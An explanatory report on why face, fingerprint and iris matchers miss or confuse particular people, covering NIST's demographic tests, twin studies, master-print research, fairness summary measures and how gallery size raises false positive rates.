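Some researchers doubt that the animal types are a useful idea. *The Biometric Menagerie - A Fuzzy and Inconsistent Concept* (Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues, 2012) argues that in iris recognition a person belongs to a type only to some degree, and that the boundaries between types are unstable and depend on how the system's owner calibrates it. On this view, "goat" describes a person's result from one system on one set of data.

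This is a good objection to labelling individuals, and Yager and Dunstone largely accept it. They recommend saying that someone is a worm with a certain algorithm and a certain quality of data, never simply that the person is a worm. The objection is weaker against the idea that people run unequal risks. Even on a continuum with blurred boundaries, people at the bad end can fail far more often than everyone else. Doddington and colleagues had expected a continuum from the start.

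The strongest evidence that some people really are hard to recognise comes from cases with a clear cause that no change of algorithm or scan would remove, such as fingers without ridges. Harvey's worst finger and the signature groups also suggest that such people exist. But they seem to be few, at least among frequent travellers with decent scanners. Most of the hard cases in the US-VISIT data were bad prints from people with good fingers, and in the iris and signature studies, changing the algorithm often changed who did badly.

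The question is more open for faces. The face studies described here date from 2006 to 2013, before neural networks became standard in face recognition. They show that older matchers had lambs and phantoms, and that pose and blur changed who looked distinctive, but they don't show whether today's matchers have trouble with the same people as one another. Neural matchers handle changes in pose and lighting much better, so many people who were goats only because of a poor photograph may no longer be. Neural matchers may also share more of their remaining errors if their developers trained them on similar collections of faces.

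A person who uses one system may not be helped if a different one would recognise them. A border gate uses the same algorithm each time to compare a traveller with their passport photograph, which may stay in use for ten years. If the photograph is poor, or the algorithm handles the traveller's face badly, the gate may reject them on every trip until the photograph or the algorithm changes.

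## Why do matchers miss or confuse particular people?

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises its face recognition tests by demographic group, attributes misses largely to poor photographs and false matches mainly to two people's faces being alike. False matches occur even when both photographs are excellent.

### Misses and the photograph

According to NIST, poor photographs raise the miss rate. For example, a photograph may have too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin, or it may show a very tall or very short person's face at an angle because nobody adjusted the camera.

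A person's height and skin tone are the same on every visit, so they can cause a bad photograph each time. When a traveller's face is 1.9 metres above the floor and a metre from a gate camera fixed at 1.6 metres, the camera views it from about 17 degrees below. In his talk, Grother put the limit for a good portrait at 5 degrees of tilt. A traveller that tall will exceed it at that gate every time, unless he bends or looks down.

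The best evidence that photographs affect who gets missed comes from running the same algorithms on different sets of them. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images from US government files. With police mugshots, which follow a standard meant to give good images of people of all races, black people had the lowest miss rates. With hurried photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different people, and the mugshot result may partly reflect the time between photographs. But when both photographs were high-quality images from immigration applications, misses were so rare that NIST had difficulty measuring any difference between groups.

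A matcher can miss someone because their enrolled photograph, even a good one, is out of date. In results from Grother's talk, a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million people and missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose enrolled photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. The algorithm did best on people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and some other algorithms were much better with teenagers.

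Recent algorithms can often match a face despite a single fault in the image. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it from a photograph with his head turned 90 degrees. A system is more likely to fail the same person every time if its algorithm is older or the image has several faults at once.

### How strangers get high scores

A neural face matcher turns a photograph into a template, which is a vector that we can picture as an arrow. The developer trains the network on a large collection of photographs labelled with people's identities, until photographs of one person give arrows pointing in nearly the same direction and photographs of different people give arrows pointing in different directions. The developer then uses the network on people who were not in the collection. The similarity score is typically based on the angle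 between two arrows, for example its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for arrows at right angles.

The network learns to use the differences that separated the people it was trained on. If the training set contained few people of some kind, training did little to spread their arrows apart, and they may end up crowded together. Suppose the threshold is a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. Two strangers from a well-represented group might be 75 degrees apart, which gives a score of 0.26 and no match. Two strangers from a poorly represented group might be only 55 degrees apart, which gives a score of 0.57, so the system would match them even if their photographs were good.

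Even a small upward shift in a group's scores can greatly increase its false matches, because these come from the extreme upper end of the scores between strangers. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold four standard deviations above the average gives a false match rate (FMR) of about 0.00003, the overall rate NIST uses in its demographic comparison. Raising one group's scores by half a standard deviation makes its FMR about seven times as high, and raising them by a full standard deviation makes it more than 40 times as high.

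NIST says that under-representation in training can cause this kind of displacement. Its main evidence is indirect. Most algorithms in the 2019 tests made many more false matches among East Asian people than among East Europeans, but a number of algorithms developed in China did not, and some had lower false match rates for East Asian faces than for white ones. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a rough indication of whose faces an algorithm was trained on. They trained no algorithms and did not try to establish causes. Developers in different countries may also differ in their methods and in the customers they test for.

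### How much do race and sex affect the score?

Matchers might also confuse people because they rely on features that a whole group shares. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, examined this by running five commercial face matchers and one commercial iris matcher on photographs of 333 volunteers. They averaged many scores for each pair of people to reduce the effect of any one odd photograph. All five face matchers gave higher scores to pairs of strangers of the same race and gender than to pairs who differed in both. The iris matcher showed no such effect.

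The researchers then used principal component analysis, which breaks a large table of numbers into separate patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. If a matcher relied entirely on nose width, the first pattern would line people up by nose width. For each pattern, they measured whether people of the same race and gender were close together. In all five face matchers, people were significantly grouped by race and gender in the two largest patterns. Over all the patterns, race and gender accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores (6% to 14%, depending on the matcher), compared with less than 2% for irises.

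So most of what a face matcher measures has nothing to do with race or gender. But 10% of the variation can produce much more than a 10% difference in false matches. Suppose pairs fall into two equally common kinds, and the kind explains 10% of the variation in bell-shaped scores. The two averages are then about two thirds of a within-kind standard deviation apart. At a threshold four standard deviations above the lower average, the higher-scoring kind has more than 13 times as many false matches. The study's 10% refers to averaged scores, so it does not convert directly into an error rate, but it is compatible with large differences in false matches.

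Howard and colleagues also tried removing the patterns that grouped people significantly, 14 of the 333 on average, and rebuilding the scores from the rest. Strangers of the same race and gender then scored more like other strangers, but same-person scores also moved closer to different-person scores, so accuracy would fall somewhat. This may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the removed patterns contained about 38% of all the variation, far more than the 10% linked to race and gender, and so removing them also discarded a good deal of information about individuals.

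The study's comparisons by race and gender covered only people who identified as Black or White, and the matchers date from 2019. The study also addresses a slightly different question from NIST's. It shows that two Black women score higher against each other than a Black woman and a White man do, but it does not explain why two strangers from one group score higher than two strangers from another.

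### Training on a more balanced collection

Experiments with academic matchers suggest that rarity in training is not the whole explanation, because balancing the training data does not remove the differences in accuracy. *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) describes 42 versions of a matcher, trained with different proportions of men and women, different image collections and different training methods. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not make the matcher equally accurate for both, and the gap was smallest when the collection contained more images of men.

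Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found a similarly surprising result for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a balanced collection, and collections weighted towards African faces also gave more even results.

These experiments support the view that the training collection matters, since changing it changed which people the matchers handled badly. They count against the simpler idea that each group needs an equal share of the collection. Some groups may need more examples than others before the network tells their members apart equally well, and some differences may come from the images or the faces themselves.

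However, academic matchers are less accurate than the leading commercial ones, and a commercial developer's collection may be different. Grother and colleagues also complain that most academic studies compare miss rates at a fixed false match rate, whereas real systems apply one fixed threshold. If a researcher sets a separate threshold for each group so that every group has the same false match rate, the results no longer show that one group's scores are shifted upward.

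### Identical twins and other relatives

For some people the cause of false matches is not in doubt. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, tested NIST's face algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Some of the images came from the Twins Days festivals in Ohio, where researchers had taken high-quality portraits, and the rest came from travel and immigration files. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold so that two strangers of the same sex had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match. Five of the most accurate algorithms gave these results on the festival portraits:

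| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Strangers of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3% to 16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

The few identical twins the algorithms told apart had different face shapes or were wearing hats. A handful of other algorithms had low false match rates for identical twins, but only because they were so inaccurate that they also failed to match two photographs of the same twin.

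Fraternal twins share about half their genes, as ordinary brothers and sisters do, so their results suggest that siblings of the same sex and similar age may also be at high risk, although NIST did not test such siblings. These siblings outnumber identical twins. According to Grother's talk, about one American in fifty has a twin of the same sex, and most of those twins are fraternal.

An ordinary test cannot reveal any of this. If testers paired Americans at random, the chance of picking a pair of identical twins would be about two in a hundred billion. Even if every pair of twins matched, the overall FMR would not noticeably change. A search for lambs would also miss twins and other pairs of look-alikes.

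Hanaoka and colleagues found that as algorithms improved on mugshots, they got no better at telling same-sex twins apart. Age helps only slightly, since scores between older twins were lower but still above the threshold. A threshold high enough to separate twins would reject so many legitimate users that the system would be useless.

Photographs can contain details that could distinguish identical twins. Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, collected photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins and found that 43 pairs had a mole, freckle or other distinguishing mark. Current matchers did not use these marks. They correctly classified just over 76% of the photograph pairs as the same person or different people, compared with 50% for guessing.

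Part of the reason may be that face networks usually work on small images. The images in this test were 112 pixels square, whereas half of NIST's festival portraits had over 800 pixels between the eyes. But some freckles are visible even at the smaller size. Training probably matters too, because a network trained on hardly any twins can learn to tell people apart by face shape without using moles.

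A more specialised design helps somewhat. *AHAN* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a network trained with each person's own twin as a hard comparison. It reached 92.3% accuracy on twins, but still got about one pair in thirteen wrong. Earlier methods reached 88.9% on twins, though they exceed 99.8% on a standard test of ordinary faces.

These accuracy figures measure something different from a 99.5% false match rate, although they look much better. Accuracy tests of this type usually choose the threshold that best separates pairs like those in the test. A phone or border gate uses a threshold chosen to tell strangers apart, because it cannot detect that the person in front of it is a twin.

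People can do better, at least with time and good images. Zang and colleagues describe an experiment in which 25 people judged 100 pairs of frontal photographs without a time limit and averaged 93%. The participants said they relied on moles, scars or freckles in more than 40% of their correct answers, but in only 15% of their wrong ones. In a different study that included turned heads, a neural matcher beat nearly all of the 87 students.

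In 2023 NIST made a twins demonstration a track in its face recognition tests, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. Grother still listed telling twins apart among NIST's benchmarks in June 2026.

Grother and Quinn analysed iris images from the 2010 Twins Days festival and saw no evidence that comparing identical twins produces different scores from comparing unrelated people. The texture of an iris appears to form largely by chance as the eye develops, so sharing genes does not make two irises match. The shape of a face depends much more on genes, so identical twins' faces remain similar even in better photographs.

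### One sample that matches many people

Unlike a twin, who is a danger to one other person, a wolf is a danger to many, and the average FMR is a poor guide to how bad the worst wolf is. Une, Otsuka and Imai proposed a measure for this in *Wolf Attack Probability* (2007). The wolf attack probability is the highest chance that any sample someone could present will match the template of a randomly chosen user.

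For the man in the earlier example whose samples match everyone else's template, the FMR is 0.1% but the wolf attack probability is 100%. If every sample had the same chance of matching, the two numbers would be equal. A tester can't try every possible sample, so a test can only give a lower bound on the wolf attack probability.

Phone fingerprint sensors are a good place to look for wolves because they are small and capture only part of a finger. The phone therefore stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. If it stores 12 partial prints and allows five tries, a stranger gets 60 comparisons. At an FMR of 0.1% per comparison, the stranger would get in about 6% of the time by chance.

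*MasterPrint* (Roy, Memon and Ross, 2017) found that some partial prints matched far more people than chance would predict. In simulations allowing five tries, such prints matched between 26% and 65% of users, depending on how many partial prints each user had stored. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2018) reported that a single artificial print could match more than a fifth of people at an FMR of 0.1%. At an FMR of 0.01%, the share fell to about 1%, which is still about a hundred times the average rate.

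In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) reported that, for each of three face matchers, fewer than ten artificial faces were enough to match over 40% of the people in a well-known collection of press photographs.

Later work makes master faces look much less dangerous. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst and colleagues (2022) tested them with six newer matchers and larger, more varied sets of faces. A master face made with one matcher did about as well against another as an ordinary stranger's face. They concluded that master faces are not a threat to face recognition systems. The result fits the fact that each network arranges face vectors in its own way, so a crowded region in one may be empty in another. It is less reassuring if an attacker has a copy of the target's own matcher.

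Wolves can also arise by accident, because false matches can come from bad photographs as well as from similar faces. Grother's talk includes a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels that got a high score against a different person. It also shows that the FMR and the miss rate both rise as people turn their heads away from the camera. A network trained on clear faces can give unpredictable results on images unlike any it was trained on, and Grother recommends keeping such images out of the matcher.

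## How does NIST measure differences between demographic groups, and what has it found?

If strangers in one group get higher scores against each other than strangers in another group do, a single threshold gives the first group more false matches. The main public evidence on the size of these differences comes from NIST's face recognition tests, which NIST ran as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, tests of identity are now part of the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and tests that process or analyse images are in a separate programme.

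Developers send NIST their algorithms, and NIST runs them on government photographs that the developers never see. Biometric Update counted more than 350 algorithms in the 1:1 test in March 2026. These are prototypes, so a finished product from the same company may behave differently.

### One threshold per algorithm

To measure false matches, NIST compares high-quality frontal portraits of two different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It calculates a false match rate (FMR) for each of the 50 groups formed by five regions, five age groups and two sexes. NIST sets a single threshold for each algorithm so that the overall FMR is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

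For its 2019 report, NIST took the threshold from a separate experiment on pairs of mugshots and applied it to every group. The overall rate is therefore not the average of the 50 group rates, and most groups can have a higher FMR than it.

NIST's 1:1 test of misses uses different photographs and a different threshold. It compares medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits, at an overall FMR of 0.00001, and gives a false non-match rate (FNMR) for each region of birth. Misses depend heavily on the photograph, so the results reflect both how well the cameras photographed each group and how well the algorithm recognised it. Because the thresholds differ, a group's FMR and FNMR in the two tables do not show how one system performs at a single setting.

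The group with the most false matches may also have the fewest misses. If an algorithm gives one group higher similarity scores, comparisons between different people in that group pass the threshold more often, but so do comparisons between two photos of the same person. NIST's guide to its search leaderboard gives an example in which one group has more false positives and fewer misses than another at the same threshold. Which group an algorithm serves worst therefore depends on the type of error.

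### Why NIST compares people who are alike

In his June 2026 talk, Grother showed FMRs for men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries, using one algorithm from the developer Innovatrics at a threshold with a nominal FMR of 0.00003. When both men came from the same country, the rates included these:

| Both men born in | False match rate | Multiple of 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 in 40,000 | 0.8 |
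| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1.4 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 9 |
| Korea | 1 in 2,700 | 12 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 13 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 21 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 22 |

In 21 of the 22 countries, the rate was above the nominal rate. But when one man was from Ghana and the other from Poland, the rate was about one in a million or lower.

Most random pairs, like the Ghanaian and the Pole, come from different groups. Suppose a test population has ten groups of equal size. The FMR is 1 in 1,000 within one group, 1 in 100,000 within each of the others, and one in a million between groups. If a tester pairs people at random, both people come from the worst-served group in only one pair in a hundred. The FMR over all pairs is about 1 in 85,000, close to the rate within each of the other nine groups, but two people from the worst-served group are about 85 times as likely to be falsely matched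 as a random pair.

Comparing similar people is also a more realistic test of security, since someone who borrows a passport will presumably choose one whose photograph looks like them. Searches also pair similar people, though no one intends it. NIST's guide plots whom search algorithms return by mistake, and the wrong person usually has the same sex and region of birth as the person in the probe.

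### Country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity

NIST's travel and immigration photographs are labeled with country of birth but not ethnicity. For the search test, NIST therefore chose countries with little recent migration between continents, which excluded France, the UK and the United States. It grouped the chosen countries into four regions: Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. The results show how algorithms perform on people born in Ghana or Nigeria, so any conclusion about Black Britons or Black Americans is an extrapolation.

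Combining countries increases the number of photographs but also mixes people who look different, which is why NIST decided against a single "Asia" group. Even one country can be very mixed. The guide lists eight ethnic groups for Nigeria, the largest making up 30% of the population.

Combining groups can produce a lower FMR than any of the groups has on its own. In Grother's chart, the FMR is 1 in 2,700 for two Korean men, 1 in 1,600 for two Vietnamese men and about 1 in 18,000 for a Korean and a Vietnamese man. If a tester put equal numbers of Korean and Vietnamese men into one "Asian" group and paired them at random, half the pairs would be mixed and the group's FMR would be about 1 in 3,600, which understates the risk for both groups.

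The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives Vietnamese and Korean people as an example of nationalities whose error rates nobody had compared. Grother's chart compares them, but only for one algorithm and only among young men.

### Turning many rates into one number

A buyer comparing hundreds of algorithms can't read 50 rates for each, so NIST also publishes summary measures. For example, suppose an algorithm's FMRs for four groups are 1, 2, 4 and 32 per 100,000.

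The arithmetic mean is 39/4 = 9.75. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product, and since 1 × 2 × 4 × 32 = 256, it is 4. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes the difference between every pair of groups. For n groups with rates x₁ to xₙ and mean m, it is

G = Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m),

where the double sum runs over all ordered pairs of groups. Here the six differences are 1, 3, 31, 2, 30 and 28, which add up to 95, or 190 when each pair counts twice. So G = 190 / (2 × 16 × 9.75), or about 0.61.

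| Summary measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst over best | 32 / 1 | 32 |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 32 / 9.75 | 3.3 |
| Worst over geometric mean | 32 / 4 | 8 |
| Gini coefficient | 190 / 312 | 0.61 |
| Gini coefficient with small-sample correction | 0.61 × 4/3 | 0.81 |

Without the correction, the highest possible G is (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 for four groups, which occurs when one group has all the false matches. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) raises that maximum to 1.

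NIST describes its Gini coefficient only as the mean absolute difference across all groups divided by the mean. Taken literally, this omits the usual factor of a half and would give 1.22 in the example. That can't be what NIST calculates, because the coefficient ranges from 0 to 1 according to its guide. Neither description shows whether NIST applies the small-sample correction, which would change the result by 2% for the 50 groups in the false match table and by 14% for the eight groups in the search test.

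The table of 1:1 results also shows how far a typical group's rate is from the geometric mean. NIST divides each group's rate by the geometric mean, takes the base-10 logarithm, ignores the sign and averages the results. In the example, the average is 0.45, so a typical group's rate differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about 2.8.

The measures give different values for the inequality in the example because they use the groups' rates differently. Worst over best uses only two groups. Worst over arithmetic mean cannot exceed the number of groups, because a very high rate also raises the mean. The geometric mean is less sensitive to one very high rate, so it is a better baseline when rates differ by factors of ten or more.

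But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low rates. Suppose the developer improves the best group's FMR from 1 to 0.01 per 100,000 and leaves the others unchanged. Nobody is worse off, but the ratio of the worst FMR to the geometric mean rises from 8 to about 25. The Gini coefficient rises only from 0.61 to 0.64. If a group has no false matches, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

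NIST discussed these problems in a 2022 draft report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (IR 8429), and asked for comments. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes one difficulty. An algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low but higher rate for another can look worse than an algorithm that is less accurate for both. For example, FMRs of 0.1 and 10 per 100,000 give a ratio of 100, while 50 and 100 give a ratio of 2, even though the first algorithm produces fewer false matches for both groups. NIST found no perfect measure, but treated worst over geometric mean as the leading candidate.

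ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) is the international standard for measuring differences between demographic groups. For two groups, it allows testers to report either a difference or a ratio. For example, false match rates of 1% and 3% differ by two percentage points or by a factor of three. For more than two groups, it includes the Gini coefficient and "worst over geometric mean", which is the highest group error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. NIST's guide describes both measures as mandatory under the standard.

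The standard also covers failure to enrol, failure to acquire a sample and transaction time, so a tester who follows it should notice a group whose faces the camera often fails to find. It provides methods for continuous variables such as age, height and skin lightness. Its introduction lists strokes, cleft lips, missing fingers and other results of illness, injury or disability as relevant but does not discuss them explicitly. ISO's catalogue lists the standard as due for revision, a stage that began in January 2025 (ISO, 2024).

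Chance alone can create a gap between the best and worst of many groups. If 50 groups all had a true FMR of 0.00003 and NIST made a million comparisons in each, it would expect 30 false matches per group. By luck, the worst group would have about 43 and the best about 18, a ratio of more than two. With that many groups and samples of that size, chance could explain a ratio of two between the extremes, but not a ratio of 20.

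Summary measures can also hide a bad result in one part of a group. To compare regions, NIST divides one region's FMR by another's (for example, East Asia's by Eastern Europe's) for each of the ten combinations of age and sex, then takes the geometric mean of the ten ratios. This compares people of the same age and sex, but if the ratio were 2 in five combinations and 50 in the other five, the published figure would be 10.

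### Combining false matches with misses

Each measure so far summarises one kind of error, so a buyer who wants a single fairness score must also decide how much a false match matters compared with a miss. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, examined two ways to combine the errors into one score and proposed a third. All three give differences in FMR a weight α between 0 and 1, and differences in FNMR a weight of 1 − α.

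The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, combines the largest gap in FMR between any two groups, A, with the largest gap in FNMR, B. The formula is FDR = 1 − (αA + (1 − α)B), and a score of 1 means perfectly fair. If the four groups in the example have FNMRs of 1%, 1%, 2% and 3%, and α is 0.5, then A is 0.00031, B is 0.02 and FDR is 0.98985. If all four groups had the same FMR, FDR would be 0.99000, so the 32-fold difference in FMR lowers the score by less than 0.0002.

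NIST scientists proposed the Inequity Rate, which avoids that problem by dividing the worst rate by the best for each kind of error. It combines the two ratios, A and B, as A^α × B^(1−α). In the example this is √(32 × 3), or 9.8. But the measure has no upper limit, so it is hard to say what counts as a bad score, and it can't be calculated if any group has a rate of zero for either kind of error.

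Howard and colleagues argued that a useful measure should weigh false matches and misses intuitively, have recognisable reference points such as a minimum and maximum, and still work when a group has no errors. They designed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE) to meet all three conditions. GARBE is α times the corrected Gini coefficient for FMR plus (1 − α) times the corrected Gini coefficient for FNMR. In the example, the coefficients are 0.81 and 0.33, so equal weights give a GARBE of 0.57. A value of 0 would mean perfect equality.

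They tried all three measures on 126 algorithms from NIST's 2019 report. FDR fell between 0.9 and 1 for more than 95% of the algorithms. Differences in false matches typically made up half of the unfairness FDR measured only when α was at least 0.99. A buyer who set α at 0.5 would therefore in effect be comparing misses alone. GARBE ranged from 0.165 to 0.618 and changed steadily with α.

This is a strong case against using FDR with ordinary weights, but GARBE's perfect record is weaker evidence, because its designers also chose the criteria. The Gini coefficient also has weaknesses. It doesn't identify the group with the highest rate, and it doesn't change if every group's error rate is multiplied by ten. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that a system that matched no one would be perfectly equal, and they warn that testers can lower the coefficient by merging groups. In the running example,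 merging the groups with rates of 1 and 32 into one with a rate of 16.5 would lower the corrected Gini from 0.81 to 0.64, and worst over geometric mean from 8 to 3.2.

Because of the first problem, they recommend considering fairness together with accuracy. They discard any algorithm if another is both more accurate and fairer, which leaves 9 of the 126. Of these, didiglobalface-001 missed the fewest people, about 0.22%, but had a GARBE of about 0.54. Another, intellifusion-001, missed about 0.38% and had a GARBE of about 0.37. This does not show that fairer algorithms are less accurate in general, because discarding algorithms this way ensures that, among those left, the more accurate ones are less fair.

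### The 2019 findings

NIST's December 2019 report *Demographic Effects* (IR 8280), by Grother and colleagues, found different patterns of misses in mugshots and border photographs. It tested algorithms from 99 developers on State Department, Department of Homeland Security and FBI photographs of 8.49 million people. NIST knew of only a few earlier studies of demographic effects in 1:1 matching and none in 1:N search.

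According to NIST's summary, false matches in the 1:1 tests were more common among Asian and African American people than among white people, often by a factor of 10 to 100 depending on the algorithm. Algorithms from US developers had high false match rates for Asian people, African Americans and native groups, and the highest rates were for American Indians. Some algorithms from Asian developers were an exception.

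For 1:N search, NIST used a single collection of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Black women had higher false positive rates than other groups, but not with every algorithm. The most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

These results describe software that is now at least seven years old. They also reflect the labels in the files, and for the mugshots, a police officer chose the recorded race. The 10-to-100 range summarizes many algorithms, and Grother said at the time that general statements across algorithms are usually incorrect.

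### Results since 2019

In July 2022, NIST published ratios comparing the worst group's error rate with the geometric mean of all groups' rates for each 1:1 algorithm then in its table. Biometric Update reported that nearly all the ratios for misses were between 1 and 2, while those for false matches ran from slightly over 6 to over 300. Every algorithm therefore had at least one group with a false match rate more than six times the typical group's. A company could truthfully advertise near-equal treatment by quoting only the ratio for misses.

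The company Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for male and female subjects across the Black and white test groups, and its privacy officer said that the claim that face recognition cannot be fair was "frozen in time". In NIST's table, the algorithm's ratio for misses was 1.01, almost exact parity, but its ratio for false matches was 20.63. The company's statement and NIST's figures could both be accurate, because the table covers more regions and age groups than the statement did.

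The developer Idemia made a similar claim soon afterwards. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the company reported near-identical false match rates between groups and said its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors. If those competitors had ratios of 20 or more, being twice as fair would still leave a large gap between groups.

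NIST updated its 1:1 false match table in March 2025. For each algorithm, the table now gives the best and worst group rates and the summary measures. It also gives separate ratios comparing East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with Eastern Europe, women with men, and people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35. Buyers can use these ratios to see which groups have higher false match rates, which they couldn't learn from a single fairness score.

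The 1:N leaderboard has separate tables for misses and false positives, with rates for men and women from four regions. NIST compares high-quality application photographs with 727,975 medium-quality border photographs of 349,746 people. NIST's guide to the leaderboard, updated in December 2025, includes examples of gaps in the false positive table. In one case, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and in another, it is about 19 times as high for West African women. Elsewhere in the table, the rate is no more than three times that of East European women.

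These figures depend partly on who is in the gallery, because a person has more chances of a false match when more similar people are enrolled. The gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. That 3.4-fold difference could explain only a small part of a 200-fold gap. West African women are the smallest group, at 10,675, so the mix of people in the gallery makes their rate look better. NIST says the table is useful for comparing algorithms on this gallery but does not predict their rates on another one.

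In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the 1:N benchmark. In the version published by the trade publication asmag, the company claims first place in searches of up to 12 million mugshots and "Top Tier in Fairness" for FPIR. A high rank is good evidence that an algorithm is better than its competitors, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm falsely matches an East Asian woman compared with an East European one. The leaderboard also reports that comparison.

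### Do the best algorithms still have a problem?

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade association, argued that people had drawn misleading conclusions from the 2019 report, which it said showed the technology working far better across racial and other groups than the press had suggested. By its count, only four of 116 algorithms had an FMR above 1% for any group. The count is correct, but 1% is a lenient limit. It is more than 300 times the overall FMR at which NIST set the thresholds, so an algorithm could stay below it and still have a very large difference between groups.

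The industry has a better argument in the 2019 search results. If the most equitable algorithms are also among the most accurate, a careful buyer doesn't have to choose between equity and accuracy. It would also be unfair to judge a leading product by a range that includes the worst of 350 submissions.

The Federation of American Scientists report concludes that accuracy has improved greatly but that differences between groups remain. It adds that these differences may be larger, and are harder to measure, outside the laboratory, where people don't cooperate with the camera. NIST's false match tests use good portraits, so they don't show how much blurred surveillance images would widen the differences.

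Part of the disagreement comes from the word "accurate". In the 1:1 test, NIST ranks algorithms by their misses at a fixed overall FMR. The ranking does not measure how much FMR differs between groups, so a developer can be near the top and still have large differences. For example, in March 2026 Biometric Update listed Innovatrics among the developers of the most accurate algorithms, but Grother's chart shows that one of its algorithms falsely matched pairs of young Ghanaian men about 26 times as often as pairs of young Russian men.

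How much that matters depends on the use. If a phone uses that algorithm and threshold, a stranger of the owner's sex, age and nationality has a 1 in 1,550 chance of unlocking it on one try. Most owners could accept that risk. In a search, the system compares each probe with everybody in the gallery, so a small difference in the chance of a false match per comparison can become a large difference in how often a person is flagged.

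The evidence therefore supports the industry's position on misses, at least with good photographs, where the ratios between groups are close to 1. It also supports the claim that some search algorithms perform much more evenly across groups than others. It does not support the general claim that the leading 1:1 algorithms have eliminated differences in false matches. A buyer would need to check the group rates for the exact algorithm and threshold on offer, since the buyer can't learn them from the company's rank or the industry's average.

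### Averages within a group

As with misses, the same rate of false matches can come from very different distributions within a group. At the rate of 1 in 1,550, about 322 of the 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 young men from Ghana would match falsely. If every pair were equally likely to do so, nearly half of the men would match at least one other man, and hardly anyone would match more than four.

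But if the algorithm matches 26 of the men to one another, they form 325 pairs, enough to account for practically every false match and leave almost none for the other 974. NIST would report the same FMR for the group in both cases. That rate would make the 974 appear to be at high risk because of their nationality, and it would greatly understate the risk to the 26, each of whom would match 25 other people.

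## How does searching a large database change who is misidentified?

A police camera compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, so the risk of a false match grows with the number of people enrolled. Even a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 adds up to a significant risk over thousands of comparisons, although NIST says one reaction to the 2019 report on demographic differences was "so what?" because such a rate looks tiny.

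### From one comparison to N

Take someone who is not in the gallery. A single comparison with a stranger correctly ends in no match with probability 1 − FMR. If the N comparisons in a search are independent and all carry the same risk, every one of them ends correctly with probability (1 − FMR)^N. Otherwise the search returns somebody, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With 10,000 people enrolled and a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. Multiplying the number of people enrolled by the FMR gives almost the same answer when the product is much smaller than 1. NIST uses this shortcut in an example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with an FMR of 1 in a million. The system mistakes one honest visitor in 2,000 for a cheat, which means about five false alerts a day if 10,000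 people visit daily.

The formula uses one FMR for everybody, but the rate varies from person to person. Suppose matchers easily confuse one man's face with others, and his personal FMR is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the average. When he is searched against the same 10,000 people, his FPIR is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Multiplying his FMR by 10,000 would give 100%, which is too high because a search that returns three wrong people still counts as one false positive.

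| Personal FMR | Gallery of 1,000 | Gallery of 10,000 | Gallery of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |

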